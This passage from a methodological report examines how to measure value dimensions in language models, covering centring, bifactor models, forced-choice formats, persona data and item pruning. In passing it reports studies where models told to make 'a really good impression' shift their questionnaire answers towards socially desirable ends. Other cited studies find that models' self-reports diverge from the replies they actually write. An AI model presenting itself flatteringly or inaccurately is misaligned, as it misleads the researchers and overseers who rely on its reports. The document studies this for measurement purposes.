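Methods for choosing the number of factors also need enough respondents. *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* notes that sample size strongly affects the accuracy of parallel analysis. Its smallest simulated sample has 200 respondents, more than the number of models in any of the value studies described so far.

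Small samples may also favour the one-trait view. *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?* simulated data with a general factor and several group factors. The analysis recovered the group-factor loadings well with 500 or more respondents but underestimated them with 200 or fewer. If the same is true when the respondents are models, a study of 50 models could make separate value factors look weaker than they are.

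*Are you coping how I'm coping?* cites advice from de Winter, Dodou and Wieringa that an exploratory analysis of a small sample is better than none if researchers interpret it carefully. But these guidelines assume independent respondents, so 60 models from six developers may provide much less information than the 60 respondents in the simulation.

### Whether a fixed population of models exists

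A sample of people usually represents a larger population, such as the adults of a country, which changes slowly. It is much less clear what population a list of 50 or 81 models represents. Developers release new models every few months and withdraw old ones, and researchers choose which to include partly based on price and access.

The mix of models can decide which factor comes first. In the earlier example of eight items on a circle, a strong general factor supplied 80% of each item's variance, and parallel analysis kept only one dimension. Suppose the general factor reflects how strongly models express a shared profile, and that the researcher drops the weaker models, which reduces its variance to a tenth. It then supplies only 29% of each item's variance:

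| Models included | General factor's eigenvalue | Each circle factor's eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and strong | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Strong only | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The items and the circle are the same in both cases, but the first sample supports the one-trait view and the second supports Schwartz's.

A factor can also disappear when new models saturate the items that measure it. Stewart and colleagues note that a saturated dataset may still measure its target well among weaker models, and they limit their conclusions to one version of one leaderboard.

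Even a single model's answers may change over time. Vogelsmeier and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which the same prompt produced noticeably different survey answers over three months.

One response is to treat the factors as a description of a named set of models on a given date, not of a wider population. This is legitimate and is enough for comparing those models, but it does not support a general claim that "language models have five value dimensions". Before making that claim, researchers should at least check that the factors reappear when they leave out each developer's models in turn and when they add the next generation of models.

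### The case for persona data

Models tend to give similar answers to value questions, so adding more models does not easily add variation. Asking a model to take on many different personas creates variation, and the researcher controls its source. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) uses this control to study how models express psychological states. It combines set personas with questionnaire scores and written explanations, and repeats the design across several model families to check whether a pattern depends on the model.

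Persona answers also matter in their own right, because people ask chatbots to play roles. Knowing how a model's values change together under instructions can help predict the effect of a new instruction.

Personas often produce less variation than hoped, though. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave seven models the PVQ-RR and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire under 200 random demographic personas. On average, about 60% of the answers fell on a single option. For items about harm and fairness, around 90% fell on two neighbouring options.

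Some values varied much more than others across personas. In three models with the necessary data, average Tradition scores ranged from 2.48 for personas without a religion to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. The effect of religion was 1.42 standard deviations on Tradition, compared with 0.32 on Universalism. The persona's sex had almost no effect on any value. A factor analysis of such answers would probably find a strong Tradition factor, mainly because the researchers varied religion and the models responded to it. Lee and colleagues caution that part of the effect may be stereotype.

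Results also depend on how researchers write the personas. In one study that Vogelsmeier and colleagues review, de Winter and colleagues had GPT-4 create 2,000 personas and found a clear factor structure in the answers to a ten-item personality test. In another, Petrov and colleagues got somewhat human-like results from GPT-4 with generic personas, but poor results with specific demographic profiles.

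Adding detail to a persona does not make it a substitute for a real person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examined how individuals depart from the average answer on particular questions. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the stable part of these departures, while a model's predictions recovered about 10%. This is a serious objection to using personas in place of human respondents, but it matters less here because this report is about the models themselves.

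Persona data would be most useful for finding how many dimensions models differ on if persona answers and models' ordinary answers shared the same factor loadings. Researchers could then estimate the loadings from thousands of persona answers and use them to place each model's ordinary answers on the same dimensions. They would first need to check that the loadings agree across models, and then that the loadings predict the ordinary answers of models left out of the estimation. If the loadings fail the second check, the persona factors describe what models can imitate, and the differences between models need a separate analysis.

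## Whether value structure remains once the common response tendency is removed

A large first factor in models' answers can coexist with a circle of values, as it does in people's answers. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, analysed six human samples, ranging from 69 British students to 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. The first principal component of the ten value scores accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance, and respondents' scores on this component correlated at 0.98 or more with their average rating. A map of the correlations still supported Schwartz's circle in all six samples.

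The circle can disappear if the analysis has no separate dimension for the general level of the ratings. Borg and Bardi also used unfolding, a technique that places respondents and values on one map, with each respondent close to the values they rate highly. For the 69 students, a two-dimensional map of the raw ratings passed a significance test but showed no circle. In three dimensions, the values lay almost entirely in one plane, in nearly the predicted order. A respondent's distance from that plane mostly reflected their average rating (correlation of −0.84).

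Researchers can account for the general level of the ratings by subtracting it (centring), by estimating it alongside the other factors (a bifactor model), or by using a format such as ranking, in which no respondent can rate everything highly.

### Centring

In the earlier example of eight items on a circle with a general factor, the eigenvalues were 4, 2 and 2. A respondent's average over the eight items contains only the general factor, because the circle's contributions to opposite items cancel. Subtracting the average therefore removes the eigenvalue of 4 and leaves the other two. Each circle factor then accounts for half of the remaining variance, as it does when there is no general factor.

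Centring also reduced the misfit in every human sample when Borg and Bardi forced the values onto a perfect circle. In the European sample, the misfit fell from 0.101 to 0.045.

#### Negative correlations that centring creates

A respondent's centred answers add up to zero, so high answers must be offset by low ones. This produces negative correlations even between unrelated items. If eight unrelated items have equal variance, centring leaves each with 7/8 of that variance and gives each pair a covariance of −1/8 of it, so each pair correlates at −1/7, or about −0.14. For p such items the correlation is −1/(p − 1), which Cadwell (2015) checks with a short simulation program.

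A perfect circle of eight items has exactly the same average correlation:

| Angle between items | Number of pairs | Circle, after centring | Unrelated items, after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 8 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| 90° | 8 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 135° | 8 | −0.71 | −0.14 |
| 180° | 4 | −1 | −0.14 |
| All pairs | 28 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

Pellert and colleagues stress that negative correlations between opposed values are central to Schwartz's theory, but after centring, these correlations do not by themselves show that the values form a circle. The evidence for a circle is a steady fall in correlation from neighbouring values to opposed ones, a pattern that Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle trace to Louis Guttman's 1954 definition of a circumplex.

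The artefact is larger when there are fewer scores. Unrelated scores will correlate at about −0.06 if there are nineteen values, −0.11 if there are ten, and −0.33 if there are only the four higher-order groups. Centring the items first and then averaging them into groups doesn't help, because the scores of equal-sized groups still add up to zero.

This changes how to read the earlier correlations from the 44 models in *Value Portrait*, which used centred scores on ten values. With such scores, unrelated values would correlate at about −0.11. Opposite values correlated at −0.19 on average, only 0.08 below that baseline, while neighbouring values correlated at 0.04, which is 0.15 above it.

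*Value Faces* (2026) gives a useful comparison from people's conversations. It reports correlations between the values expressed in 5,869 passages from 79 chat logs:

| Steps apart on the circle | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −0.13 |
| 5 (opposites) | −0.19 |

Opposite values correlate at −0.19 here too, but here the correlations fall with each step from neighbouring to opposite values. The correlations average slightly above zero, so centring did not produce the negative ones. The pattern also remained after adjusting for differences in people's overall level. Part of the pattern may still come from the annotation, if the passages' raters already thought of certain values as belonging together.

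#### Building a random baseline

The formula −1/(p − 1) assumes that all items vary equally. If one of eight unrelated items has three times the standard deviation of the others, then after centring it correlates at −0.38 with each of the other seven, while those seven remain uncorrelated with one another. It will look like the opposite of every other item. This is a risk with language models, whose answers are very similar on many value items and differ widely on a few.

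An analyst can build a safer baseline by shuffling each item's answers among the models, which keeps the item's spread but breaks its links with other items. The analyst then centres the shuffled table, calculates the correlations, and repeats the whole procedure many times. A circle is credible only if the real correlations fall with distance around it more clearly than the shuffled ones do.

The random data used in parallel analysis also need to be centred. After centring, the correlation matrix of eight unrelated items has seven eigenvalues of 1.14 and one of 0. Under the old rule of keeping every eigenvalue above 1, we would retain seven factors from noise.

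#### What centring deletes, distorts and leaves behind

A person's average rating may reflect a real trait. Borg and Bardi suggest that people who rate most values highly are more "value-guided", meaning values matter more in their lives. In the European sample, the average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself, but at only 0.07 with attending religious services. Centring removes this information. For example, the correlation between Benevolence and a sense of direction fell from 0.19 to 0.04. A response tendency could also produce part of this pattern, since people who rate values highly may also rate their own lives highly.

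For language models, the corresponding trait might be a general readiness to treat any value as important. Researchers can't use centred data to test whether such a trait exists.

Centring can also distort the results of a questionnaire that covers only part of the circle. For example, if there are three noise-free items at 0°, 45° and 90° and no general factor, the items at 0° and 90° are uncorrelated before centring but correlate at −0.96 afterwards, because the average subtracted from each item contains much of what the three share. An analyst would see a strong conflict between two unrelated values.

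Differences in strength remain after centring. Dividing each model's centred ratings by their standard deviation removes these differences, but it also magnifies the noise in the answers of models whose ratings barely vary.

Rudnev (2020), in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, reviewed the arguments for centring human value ratings and ran a small simulation. Centring increased bias when the value factors correlated positively with one another or with the general factor. Not centring caused bias when the general factor was large compared with the value factors, and when the value factors correlated negatively. Rudnev concludes that no general recommendation is possible. This makes it hard to choose a method for language models, because the relations between the value factors are what researchers are trying to discover. It is sensible to report results with and without centring.

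### Estimating the general factor instead of subtracting it

A bifactor model keeps the general factor so that researchers can study it. For the eight items, it would have one general factor and two circle factors, and every item could load on all three. Researchers could then check whether a language model's position on the general factor correlates with its refusal rate or changes under a different instruction.

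The general factor's loadings can also differ between items, whereas centring subtracts the same amount from every answer. Centring therefore can't fully remove the shared component that Plisiecki and colleagues found, which is related to social desirability and affects some items much more than others.

If all the loadings are free, the analyst can rotate the three factors into one another without changing the fit, and so cannot tell from the data alone which one is the response tendency. One solution is to require equal loadings on the general factor, which makes the model similar to centring but keeps the general score. Another is to let the loadings differ but set them using separate evidence, such as human ratings of how desirable each item is.

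Analysts sometimes discard the first factor. Schwartz, quoted by Borg and Bardi, attributes the first unrotated factor to scale use and recommends plotting value items on the second and third. This works for people because the first factor is almost identical to the average rating, but it can fail for models. In the earlier example with only strong models, the general factor had an eigenvalue of 2.3 and each circle factor had an eigenvalue of 2.9, so discarding the largest factor would remove half of the circle and keep the response tendency. A study should report how strongly the first factor correlates with the models' average ratings before discarding it.

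### Forced choice

A respondent who has to choose between two statements cannot agree with both. Suppose the wish to look good adds 2 points to the appeal of every favourable statement. On a rating scale, all those statements get higher ratings. But if the respondent has to choose between two of them with appeals of 1.0 and 0.4, the appeals rise to 3.0 and 2.4. The difference is still 0.6, so the choice stays the same.

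Simply counting how often a respondent chooses each value brings back the problem with centring, because every respondent's counts add up to the same total. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. Abdi (2022) points out that ordinary factor analysis assumes that numbers from different respondents are on the same scale, which ipsative scores do not satisfy. Item response models avoid the counts by treating each choice as the result of a difference in appeal:

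choice signal = (appeal of right statement − appeal of left statement)/√2

The appeal of a statement depends on the respondent's position on the trait it measures and on the statement's discrimination.

#### A test with honest and flattering answers

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) compared ratings with forced choice in nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The questionnaire measured the Big Five personality traits, not values. Each model answered as 50 invented personas with known trait levels, once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to give "a really good impression".

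The team measured the effect of the second instruction with an item response model that put all the answers on a common scale:

effect size = average change in a trait score / standard deviation of the changes across personas

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so that a positive effect always meant a move towards the socially desirable end.

For the forced-choice version, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement was on a nine-point scale. On a separate set of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. An optimisation program then formed 30 pairs of statements that were about different traits but almost equally desirable, such as "Accept people as they are" and "Enjoy hearing new ideas". The desirability gap within a pair averaged 0.03 points and was at most 0.18. Models indicated on a seven-point scale which statement in each pair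 was more accurate and by how much.

The flattering instruction had a significant effect in all 45 combinations of model and trait when models rated the 60 statements separately, but in only 4 when the same statements were presented in matched pairs. The pairs recovered the personas' intended traits less well, but most correlations with the intended levels were still at least 0.50.

The format itself explains part of the fall from 45 to 4. In all 30 pairs, the two statements either both point towards the desirable end of their traits or both point away from it. If the instruction moves all five traits equally towards the desirable end, the difference within each pair hardly changes. The result shows that the scores are protected from a general shift, but not that the models stopped giving flattering answers. A real general difference between respondents would be just as hard to detect. This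 may explain some of the loss in recovery, because the personas' desirable traits tended to occur together. The pairs also provide 30 answers instead of 60, which makes the scores noisier and the effect size smaller.

The experiment also does not show how much social desirability contributes to the differences between models under ordinary instructions, because a shift shared by all models does not change the factors.

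Okada and colleagues recommend matched pairs for value surveys too, but matching is harder there. Schwartz defines values as desirable goals, so holding desirability constant may remove part of what the questionnaire measures. A test writer would also need statements about power that are as appealing as statements about kindness, and might have to make the power statements unusually mild to achieve this.

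*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (2025) compared forced choice with ratings in six models and found that forced choice captured personality differences between models better and that its results depended less on the temperature setting.

### Ranking 140 statements

The ranking study by Zheng and colleagues, described earlier, used a stricter format, the Q-sort, in which respondents place a fixed number of statements in each column. The 35 people sorted the 140 statements into nine columns, from −4 for the lowest priority to +4 for the highest. Eight statements had to go in each end column and 28 in the middle one. A program assigned the 12 models' rankings to the same columns, which gave 240 model sorts.

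Every sort has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.14, so the format removes differences in both overall level and strength, whereas centring removes only differences in level. But a model with hardly any preferences must still put eight statements at each extreme, which turns a flat profile into noise.

The human analysis found three factors, each a viewpoint shared by a group of people rather than an axis such as openness against conservation. Q methodology correlates people with one another across the statements, not statements across people. The team named the viewpoints Empathic Protection (defined by the sorts of 22 participants), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). The viewpoints hardly changed when the team left out one participant at a time.

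Each model's map of the statements comes from variation among its own ten runs, so its weak match with the human map is not evidence about the dimensions on which models differ from one another. The runs can also vary very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs at temperature 0 correlated at 0.997 on average, so its map reflects only tiny changes in an almost fixed ranking.

A more relevant analysis of the same data could average each model's ten runs, giving one row per model. Even GPT-5.1, whose runs agreed least, had an average correlation of 0.47 between runs, so its averaged ranking would have a reliability of about 0.90 by the earlier formula for alpha. Twelve models from four families are too few to establish factors, but the format could be used with more models.

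It is less certain that the rankings measure values. The team correlated each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints and kept the best match. Across models, the median correlation was only 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. Ranking 140 statements in a single reply may be too hard for the models, and shorter comparisons would help test this.

### Whether questionnaire profiles match ordinary responses

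Even a circle that survives all these corrections might exist only in questionnaire answers. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the replies they were likely to write. The team scored each model's values with the 40-item and 21-item PVQ, then calculated how likely the model was to write each of 520 prepared replies to 104 real questions, using the replies from *Value Portrait* that people's ratings had linked to particular values.

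| Comparison of value rankings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 40-item PVQ and 21-item PVQ | 0.74 |
| 40-item PVQ and reply probabilities | 0.31 |
| 21-item PVQ and reply probabilities | 0.28 |

The 21-item form is adapted from the 40-item one, so some of their agreement is unsurprising. But the questionnaires clearly predict the replies poorly. In all eight models, Power ranked higher and Hedonism lower in the replies than in the 40-item PVQ.

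The value an item measures explained 53% of the variance in a model's questionnaire ratings, compared with 23% for random groupings. In the reply probabilities, it explained about 4%, the same as random groupings would. The replies themselves don't fully account for this loss of grouping by value, because when people rated the same replies, the value explained 8% of the variance, compared with 2% by chance.

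To test whether the items group together because models recognise them, the team rewrote each item to make the value it measures less obvious. The share of variance explained fell from 53% to 43%, but it fell in only five of the eight models, so the evidence is weak. The team also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuning raised the share from 42% to 61% on the original items and left it at about 45% on the rewritten ones. This suggests that tuning strengthens the response to recognisable wording, though four pairs are too few to be sure.

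The way the team scored replies may exaggerate the mismatch. They added up the log-probabilities of all the words in a reply, which gives longer replies lower scores, but the mismatch remained when they corrected for length. They also did not compare each reply with the others to the same question, so a value's score depends partly on which questions it appears in. Centring the scores by subtracting each question's average would help check whether this matters.

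These results concern how each model ranks its own values, not how models differ from one another. Two methods could disagree about whether a model puts kindness above security and still agree about which models favour kindness most. Testing whether they agree on this would require questionnaire answers and ordinary replies from several dozen models.

The mismatch extends to personas. When the team told models to answer as people of a given age, gender, education or political orientation, the changes in their 40-item PVQ scores resembled real differences between groups of Europeans, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. For the reply probabilities, the similarity was −0.03. Dimensions found in a persona's questionnaire answers may therefore not appear in the replies a model would write as that persona.

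## How selecting items under a one-trait model can erase value structure

Value structure can also disappear before the main analysis, when a researcher chooses which items to keep. Test designers usually start with a large pool of items and prune those that add little. The usual pruning methods assume that all the items measure one trait. If models' values form a circle, these methods tend to remove the items that measure the second axis, and the shorter questionnaire then looks like evidence that there was only one axis.

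No published study appears to have pruned a value questionnaire for language models in this way, although the adaptive test of "value conformity" described earlier comes close. The argument therefore rests on a worked example and on studies of ability and safety tests.

### Item information

Pruning under a one-trait model has four steps:

1. Fit a one-factor model, such as the two-parameter logistic model, to the whole response matrix.
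2. Calculate how much information each item gives about the factor.
3. Drop the items that give the least.
4. Refit the model to the remaining items, and repeat until the test is short enough or fits well enough.

Information measures how far an answer narrows down a respondent's position. In the two-parameter model, an item's information is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

where a is the discrimination and P is the probability that a respondent at position θ answers yes. P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when yes and no are equally likely. An item that almost every model answers in the same way therefore gives little information. The discrimination is squared, so an item with a discrimination of 2 gives up to 1.0 unit of information, while an item with a discrimination of 1 gives at most 0.25. For a six-point rating the formula is longer, but information still grows with the square of the discrimination.

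The information from different items adds up, and the standard error of a respondent's estimated position is roughly 1/√(total information). A test of 25 items that each give 1.0 unit of information has a standard error of 0.2.

### Why a good item can look like noise

In a one-trait model, an answer depends only on the respondent's position on the trait and on chance. Suppose language models differ on two unrelated axes, care against wealth and novelty against obedience, and an item about novelty loads 0.8 on the second axis and 0 on the first. A two-dimensional model gives this item a high discrimination of 2.27 on the second axis. A one-trait model whose single factor is care against wealth gives it a discrimination of 0, because a language model's position on that factor does not help predict its answer. An item that language models answered at random would also get 0.

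An item halfway between the axes loads 0.57 on both. The one-trait model treats the item's variance from the second axis as noise, so it gives the item a discrimination of 1.17, although the item's overall discrimination in two dimensions is also 2.27.

Answers to the novelty item correlate negatively with answers about obedience, whereas random answers correlate with nothing. An analyst who looks only at item information will not see this difference.

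### Ten items on a circle

Suppose a pool has ten items on a circle. Two are at 0° (care), two are at 180° (wealth), and one each is at 45°, 90° (novelty), 135°, 225°, 270° (obedience) and 315°. The circle accounts for 64% of each item's variance and noise for the other 36%. The table ignores the signs of the loadings.

| Position | Number of items | Loading on first axis | Loading on second axis | One-trait discrimination | Highest information |
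|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 180° | 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 2.27 | 1.28 |
| 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° | 4 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.17 | 0.34 |
| 90°, 270° | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

A fitted one-factor model would give slightly different loadings, about 0.82 and 0.52 instead of 0.80 and 0.57, but in the same order. The analyst drops the two items with no information, refits the model, and then drops the four weakest remaining items.

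| Items left | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 29% |
| 8 | 53% | 21% |
| 4 | 73% | 9% |

The final 9% is pure noise, and the second axis is gone. The first component's share has risen from 42% to 73%, although the models and their values have not changed. A one-factor model now reproduces every correlation exactly, so the RMSEA is 0 and the CFI is 1. The items about novelty and obedience could have revealed the misfit, because they correlated at −0.64 in the full pool where a one-trait model predicts 0, but they were removed first.

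Other common checks would not reveal the problem either. If all the items have a difficulty of 0, the total information for a respondent at 0 falls only from 6.5 to 5.1, so the standard error rises from 0.39 to 0.44 while the test becomes 60% shorter. Once the items with negative loadings on the first axis are reversed, the four-item total correlates at 0.96 with the ten-item total. Two models that agree about care and wealth but hold opposite views on novelty and obedience now get the same expected score on every remaining item, yet a researcher who checks only whether the short test reproduces the full score will conclude that it works.

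### When the first factor is refusal

If the largest factor is a response tendency, pruning keeps the items that measure this tendency best. Suppose eight items are evenly spaced around a circle, and the four at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° concern topics that models often avoid, such as religion. These four load 0.8 on refusal, so refusal accounts for 64% of their variance, and values account for 16%. In the other four, refusal accounts for 16% and values for 64%. Refusal is then the largest factor in the pool, and the one-trait discriminations are about 2.3 for the sensitive items and 0.7 for the rest.

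| Items | Variance due to refusal | Variance due to values | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| The four that pruning keeps | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| The four that pruning drops | 16% | 64% | 20% |

The analyst would have made a much better questionnaire about values by keeping the items that the method rejected. Centring the answers before selecting items would not solve the problem, because refusal affects some items more than others.

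Losing value structure this way is a realistic risk, at least in safety tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors across eight benchmarks, but when they allowed only one dimension, it was refusal strictness. In value questionnaires that accept only numerical answers, the single dimension is more likely to be self-presentation. Pruning might then favour items about feelings and inner life, whatever value they were written to measure.

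### How the item pool decides which value survives

Care against wealth was the first component in the ten-item example only because the pool had two items at each end of that axis. If the duplicates had been about novelty and obedience instead, those items would have survived and the items about care and wealth would have been dropped. With one item at each of the eight positions, the two components would tie at 36.5% each, and chance differences in the sample of models would determine the direction of the single factor. Which values survive can therefore depend on how many items someone happened to write about each.

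Real item pools are often unbalanced. *Value Portrait* compares its items with those in ValueNet and FULCRA, two other collections of texts labelled with Schwartz's ten values. The most common value has 3.7 times as many items as the least common in *Value Portrait*, 9.8 times in ValueNet and 18.4 times in FULCRA. In ValueNet, 22.9% of the items concern Benevolence and 2.4% concern Conformity. The imbalance matters less when researchers score each value separately, but a one-factor model fitted to the whole pool will tend to reflect the values with the most items.

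Each round of pruning makes the imbalance worse. In the ten-item example, items about care and wealth make up 40% of the pool at the start, 50% after the first round and 100% after the second. Methods with several factors can have a milder form of the problem. Ye and colleagues dropped 31 of their 123 value words because these words made the pattern of loadings less clear, and words that lie between two factors on a circle will always do that.

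### Short tests for separate factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided the main error by testing for dimensions first and then building a 25-item test for each of their three factors. The 75 items make up less than 2% of the full set. In each of 20 random splits, the team chose the items using three quarters of the language models and tested them on the remaining quarter. They compared the results with those from random item sets of the same length, with the same number of items from each benchmark.

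| Short test | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The team also tried one pooled test that spread the same number of items over all eight benchmarks. The pooled test's ranking of models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answers, correlated with the full ranking at only 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the separate truthfulness test. Part of this drop probably comes from having fewer items about truthfulness, but that is also a result of pooling, because a small factor gets less space when all factors share one test.

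Random items did almost as well as chosen ones for contextual harm, and not much worse for refusal strictness. Random selection does not favor the first factor, so on average it preserves the balance of the original pool. For the combined score over all eight benchmarks, the fixed set of chosen items did better than random sets with 10 to 50 items, but random sets did better beyond that. A researcher who can run a longer test may therefore gain little from choosing items by information.

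### Whether the chosen items stay the best

Even when one trait is enough, the highest discrimination estimates are partly due to chance. Every estimate contains some error, and an analyst who picks the 25 highest out of hundreds will pick many that are too high. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by randomly splitting their models into two halves, using the first half to pick the 25 most discriminating items, and using the second to estimate those items' discrimination again. They averaged the results over ten splits.

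| Benchmark | Discrimination kept, no prior | Discrimination kept, with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

An item's maximum information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so an item that keeps 28% of its discrimination keeps only about 8% of its maximum information, and one that keeps 68% keeps about 46%.

Priors also raise these percentages automatically to some extent, because they pull extreme estimates in both halves towards ordinary values. A strong enough prior would give every item the same discrimination and a retention of 100%, but provide no information about which items are best. The higher percentages show that the estimates have become more realistic, but not that the method now picks the right items.

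Which items are selected also depends on the statistical model. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted three item response models to the answers of about 100 small language models on two benchmarks, one of school mathematics in 11 languages and one of general knowledge in seven. With each statistical model, they kept the half of the items that gave the most information about a respondent at position 0. They measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of items in both by the number in either. Two random halves would have an overlap of about 0.33.

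| Statistical models compared | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Equal discriminations and two-parameter | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Equal discriminations and three-parameter | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Two-parameter and three-parameter | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Which items are selected also depends on the ability level that the test targets. In the mathematics benchmark, the items that the two-parameter model chose for respondents one unit below 0 had an overlap of only 0.23 with those it chose for respondents one unit above. The two sets shared about 47 of their 125 items, fewer than the roughly 62 expected by chance. Shortening a value questionnaire similarly requires choosing which part of the value axis to measure most precisely. A questionnaire pruned for models in the middle of the care–wealth axis could lose the items that separate models at either end.

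Selecting items with a more complex statistical model did not give better results. On general knowledge, Dhar and colleagues compared unseen language models' rankings on the selected half of the items with their rankings on the full set. The median correlation was 1.00 when the statistical model assumed equal discriminations, 0.83 with the two-parameter model and 0.69 with the three-parameter model. Randomly selected items gave about 0.70.

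Discrimination also hardly carried over between translations of the same item. Its average rank correlation between languages was about 0.10, compared with roughly 0.5 for difficulty. Estimation error explains only part of this, because when the models were split into two halves, the two sets of estimates for the same language correlated at about 0.61. How sharply an item separates models therefore seems to depend a good deal on its wording. If this is also true of value items, pruning the same questionnaire in English and in Chinese would keep different items. The evidence comes from questions with right answers and from models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so it may not apply fully to value ratings or to the largest models.

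### Items that measure several values

Value items often relate to several values at once, which psychologists call cross-loading. In the data for *Value Portrait*, the items of the 21-item PVQ each correlated with 2.62 of the ten values on average. Pruning would do less damage if each item measured only one value, because a researcher could then protect a few items for each.

The benchmark's own items show the same pattern. Whenever people's ratings of a reply correlated with two values at more than 0.3 in absolute value, the researchers counted the steps between those values on the circle. The values were 1.59 steps apart on average when the correlations had the same sign and 3.54 when the signs differed, compared with 2.78 for all pairs of ten evenly spaced values. Some of this pattern is automatic, because the raters' own scores for neighbouring values tend to correlate, but it is also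 what items spread around a circle would produce.

In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined the wording instead, by asking a language model which of the ten values each item of the 40-item PVQ was relevant to. The model always included the intended value, but it assigned 17 items to two or three values. For example, it linked an item about being curious to Stimulation as well as Self-Direction. This method detects overlap in meaning, which may not match the loadings in models' answers. Zhang and colleagues likewise allowed each question in the World Values Survey to count towards more than one value.

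Chen and colleagues suggest rewording such items so that each measures only one value. Their new version of the curiosity item is about forming opinions through careful reasoning. Rewording would make separate scores easier to interpret, but it could distort the circular structure, which needs some items that load on both axes. If a test writer rewords or removes all of those items, the answers may form separate clusters even when the underlying values blend gradually into one another.

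### The case for pruning

Large benchmarks are expensive to run, and adding items does not always improve them. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a one-trait model to the answers of 12 language models to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They selected the 1,000 most informative items and compared the resulting ranking of the language models with one based on people's preferences between models' answers. Among the stronger models, agreement rose from 0.24 with all the items to 0.90 with the selected ones, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

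The improvement is large but rests on few models. The published figures imply only seven, which form 21 pairs. The full set of items matched people's ordering on 13 of those pairs, and the chosen items matched it on 20. With weaker models included, the figures imply that the full set matched on 37 of 45 pairs and the chosen items on 38.

When Zhou and colleagues chose items by discrimination alone in the same study, the stronger models all got practically the same score, because the items separated only weak models from strong ones. Something similar could happen with values. If models differ mainly in how strongly they express a shared profile, the most discriminating items may separate flat profiles from pronounced ones and reveal little about how models with pronounced profiles differ.

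Zhou and colleagues could check their selection against a preference ranking, an outside standard of which model is better overall, but no outside ranking shows which values a model holds. Selecting items also saves less in value research, since the questionnaires are already short. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, lists a study by Zhang and Han that gave the full 57-item Schwartz Value Survey to 30 models and collected more than 50,000 answers.

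Removing items that every model answers the same way doesn't change the factors, however many there are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped 188 of their 5,255 items because models had not answered them or had all given the same answer. Items with uniform answers are still worth keeping on file, since later models may disagree about them.

Bad wording is another good reason to remove an item, but low discrimination does not prove that an item is bad, because the item may just measure something else. Hardy and colleagues tested their measures of item quality on benchmarks in which expert review or statistical checks had already identified faulty items. Designers of value questionnaires can also check for faults separately, by reading each low-discrimination item or asking people to rate its clarity before deleting it.

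Screens for unfair items have the same weakness. When Stewart and colleagues compared developers, they found that far fewer items looked unfair if they matched models on three scores instead of one. Deleting every item flagged when matching on one score could have removed real differences in behaviour along with any faults.

Pruning items under one trait is harmless if a single ordering of the models explains the answers to every item. *Zipbench* (2026), a method for shortening benchmarks, checks for this before removing items. It ran 20 language models repeatedly on four benchmarks and estimated each model's chance of answering each item correctly. A single ordering was consistent with the results, though the models varied widely in ability, which makes a single ordering more likely to fit. The invented matrix of four models would fail such a check. For a benchmark with six different measures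 of document reading, *Zipbench* shortened each measure separately rather than using a combined score.

Pruning also does little harm if the researcher wants only to rank models on one named axis and says so. The four items left in the ten-item example are a good short test of care versus wealth, but they are not evidence that models differ only on that axis.

### Safeguards

The best protection is to count the dimensions in the full pool before removing any items. Stewart and colleagues did this by comparing the eigenvalues of their item correlations with a cutoff, and more than one exceeded it. Doing this first can also help more than any later refinement. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the one benchmark that pointed the opposite way, the rank correlation between a random 25-item test and the combined score rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than they got by replacing random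 items with any of their selection methods.

A second safeguard is to set a quota for each value or part of the circle. In the ten-item example, keeping one item each at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° also leaves four items, but two components now explain 41% of the variance each. This selection keeps both axes, although it cannot distinguish a circle from two separate oppositions. Keeping one item at each of the eight positions would allow that test and remove only the two duplicates. Quotas suit studies with few models because they do not rely on estimated discriminations. However, they require a theory of which values exist, so they might leave out a value peculiar to language models that nobody has thought of.

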